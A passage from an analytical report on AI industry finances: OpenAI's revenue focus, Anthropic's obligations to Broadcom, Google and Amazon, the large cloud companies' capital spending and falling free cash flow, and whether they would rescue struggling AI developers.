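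Weak sales can also change what researchers work on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in early December that the company's most important measure before it goes public would no longer be the number of users but "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. OpenAI had already closed its video model Sora and concentrated on products for programmers and businesses. Focusing on early revenue could help frontier development by ending side projects, or hurt it by discouraging research that takes years to earn money. OpenAI is also developing a custom chip and consumer devices, which it could delay before cutting work on its main models.

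If sales fall short, suppliers may prefer to renegotiate than let a customer default. Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, and if it defaulted, Broadcom would lose those sales and have to compensate lenders. Fewer companies use Google's chips, which Broadcom helps produce, than Nvidia's, so they are harder to lease to another customer. Broadcom might lose less by delivering later or accepting lower payments for a time.

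Anthropic would have less bargaining power with Google and Amazon. If only Anthropic were struggling, the two companies could rent the chips it uses to another customer or use them for their own models. If demand for AI were weak everywhere, they would have more reason to keep Anthropic as a customer but less money to help it.

### Whether the cloud companies would step in

The four largest cloud and AI operators spent $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their spending plans for the year, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives Microsoft's quarterly figure.

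| Company | Third quarter | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI's planned cash shortfall of $40 billion would be only about 4% of that.

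But they have little cash to spare. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to invest $1.16 trillion in 2027 and end the year with a shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The four companies can borrow, and the rating agency Moody's still considers their finances very strong, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). But Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October after disappointing results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

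The cloud companies also depend on the developers they might have to rescue. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion between them. In return, they sell its AI through their platforms, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Amazon has good reasons to help because it owns roughly 9% of Anthropic and has agreed to invest up to another $15 billion if the company meets certain conditions.

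If help didn't come, much of the compute would still be available. At one of the Fluidstack sites, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying, and Broadcom can take over Anthropic's chip lease or arrange a sale of the chips. A buyer could use them to train frontier models, host cheaper ones or do something unrelated to AI.

Google is the most likely to use the chips for frontier models, since it already trains its own and knows how to use the hardware. But it now has to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If both released models less often, Google could stay ahead while spending less on research, and use more of its new compute to serve customers.
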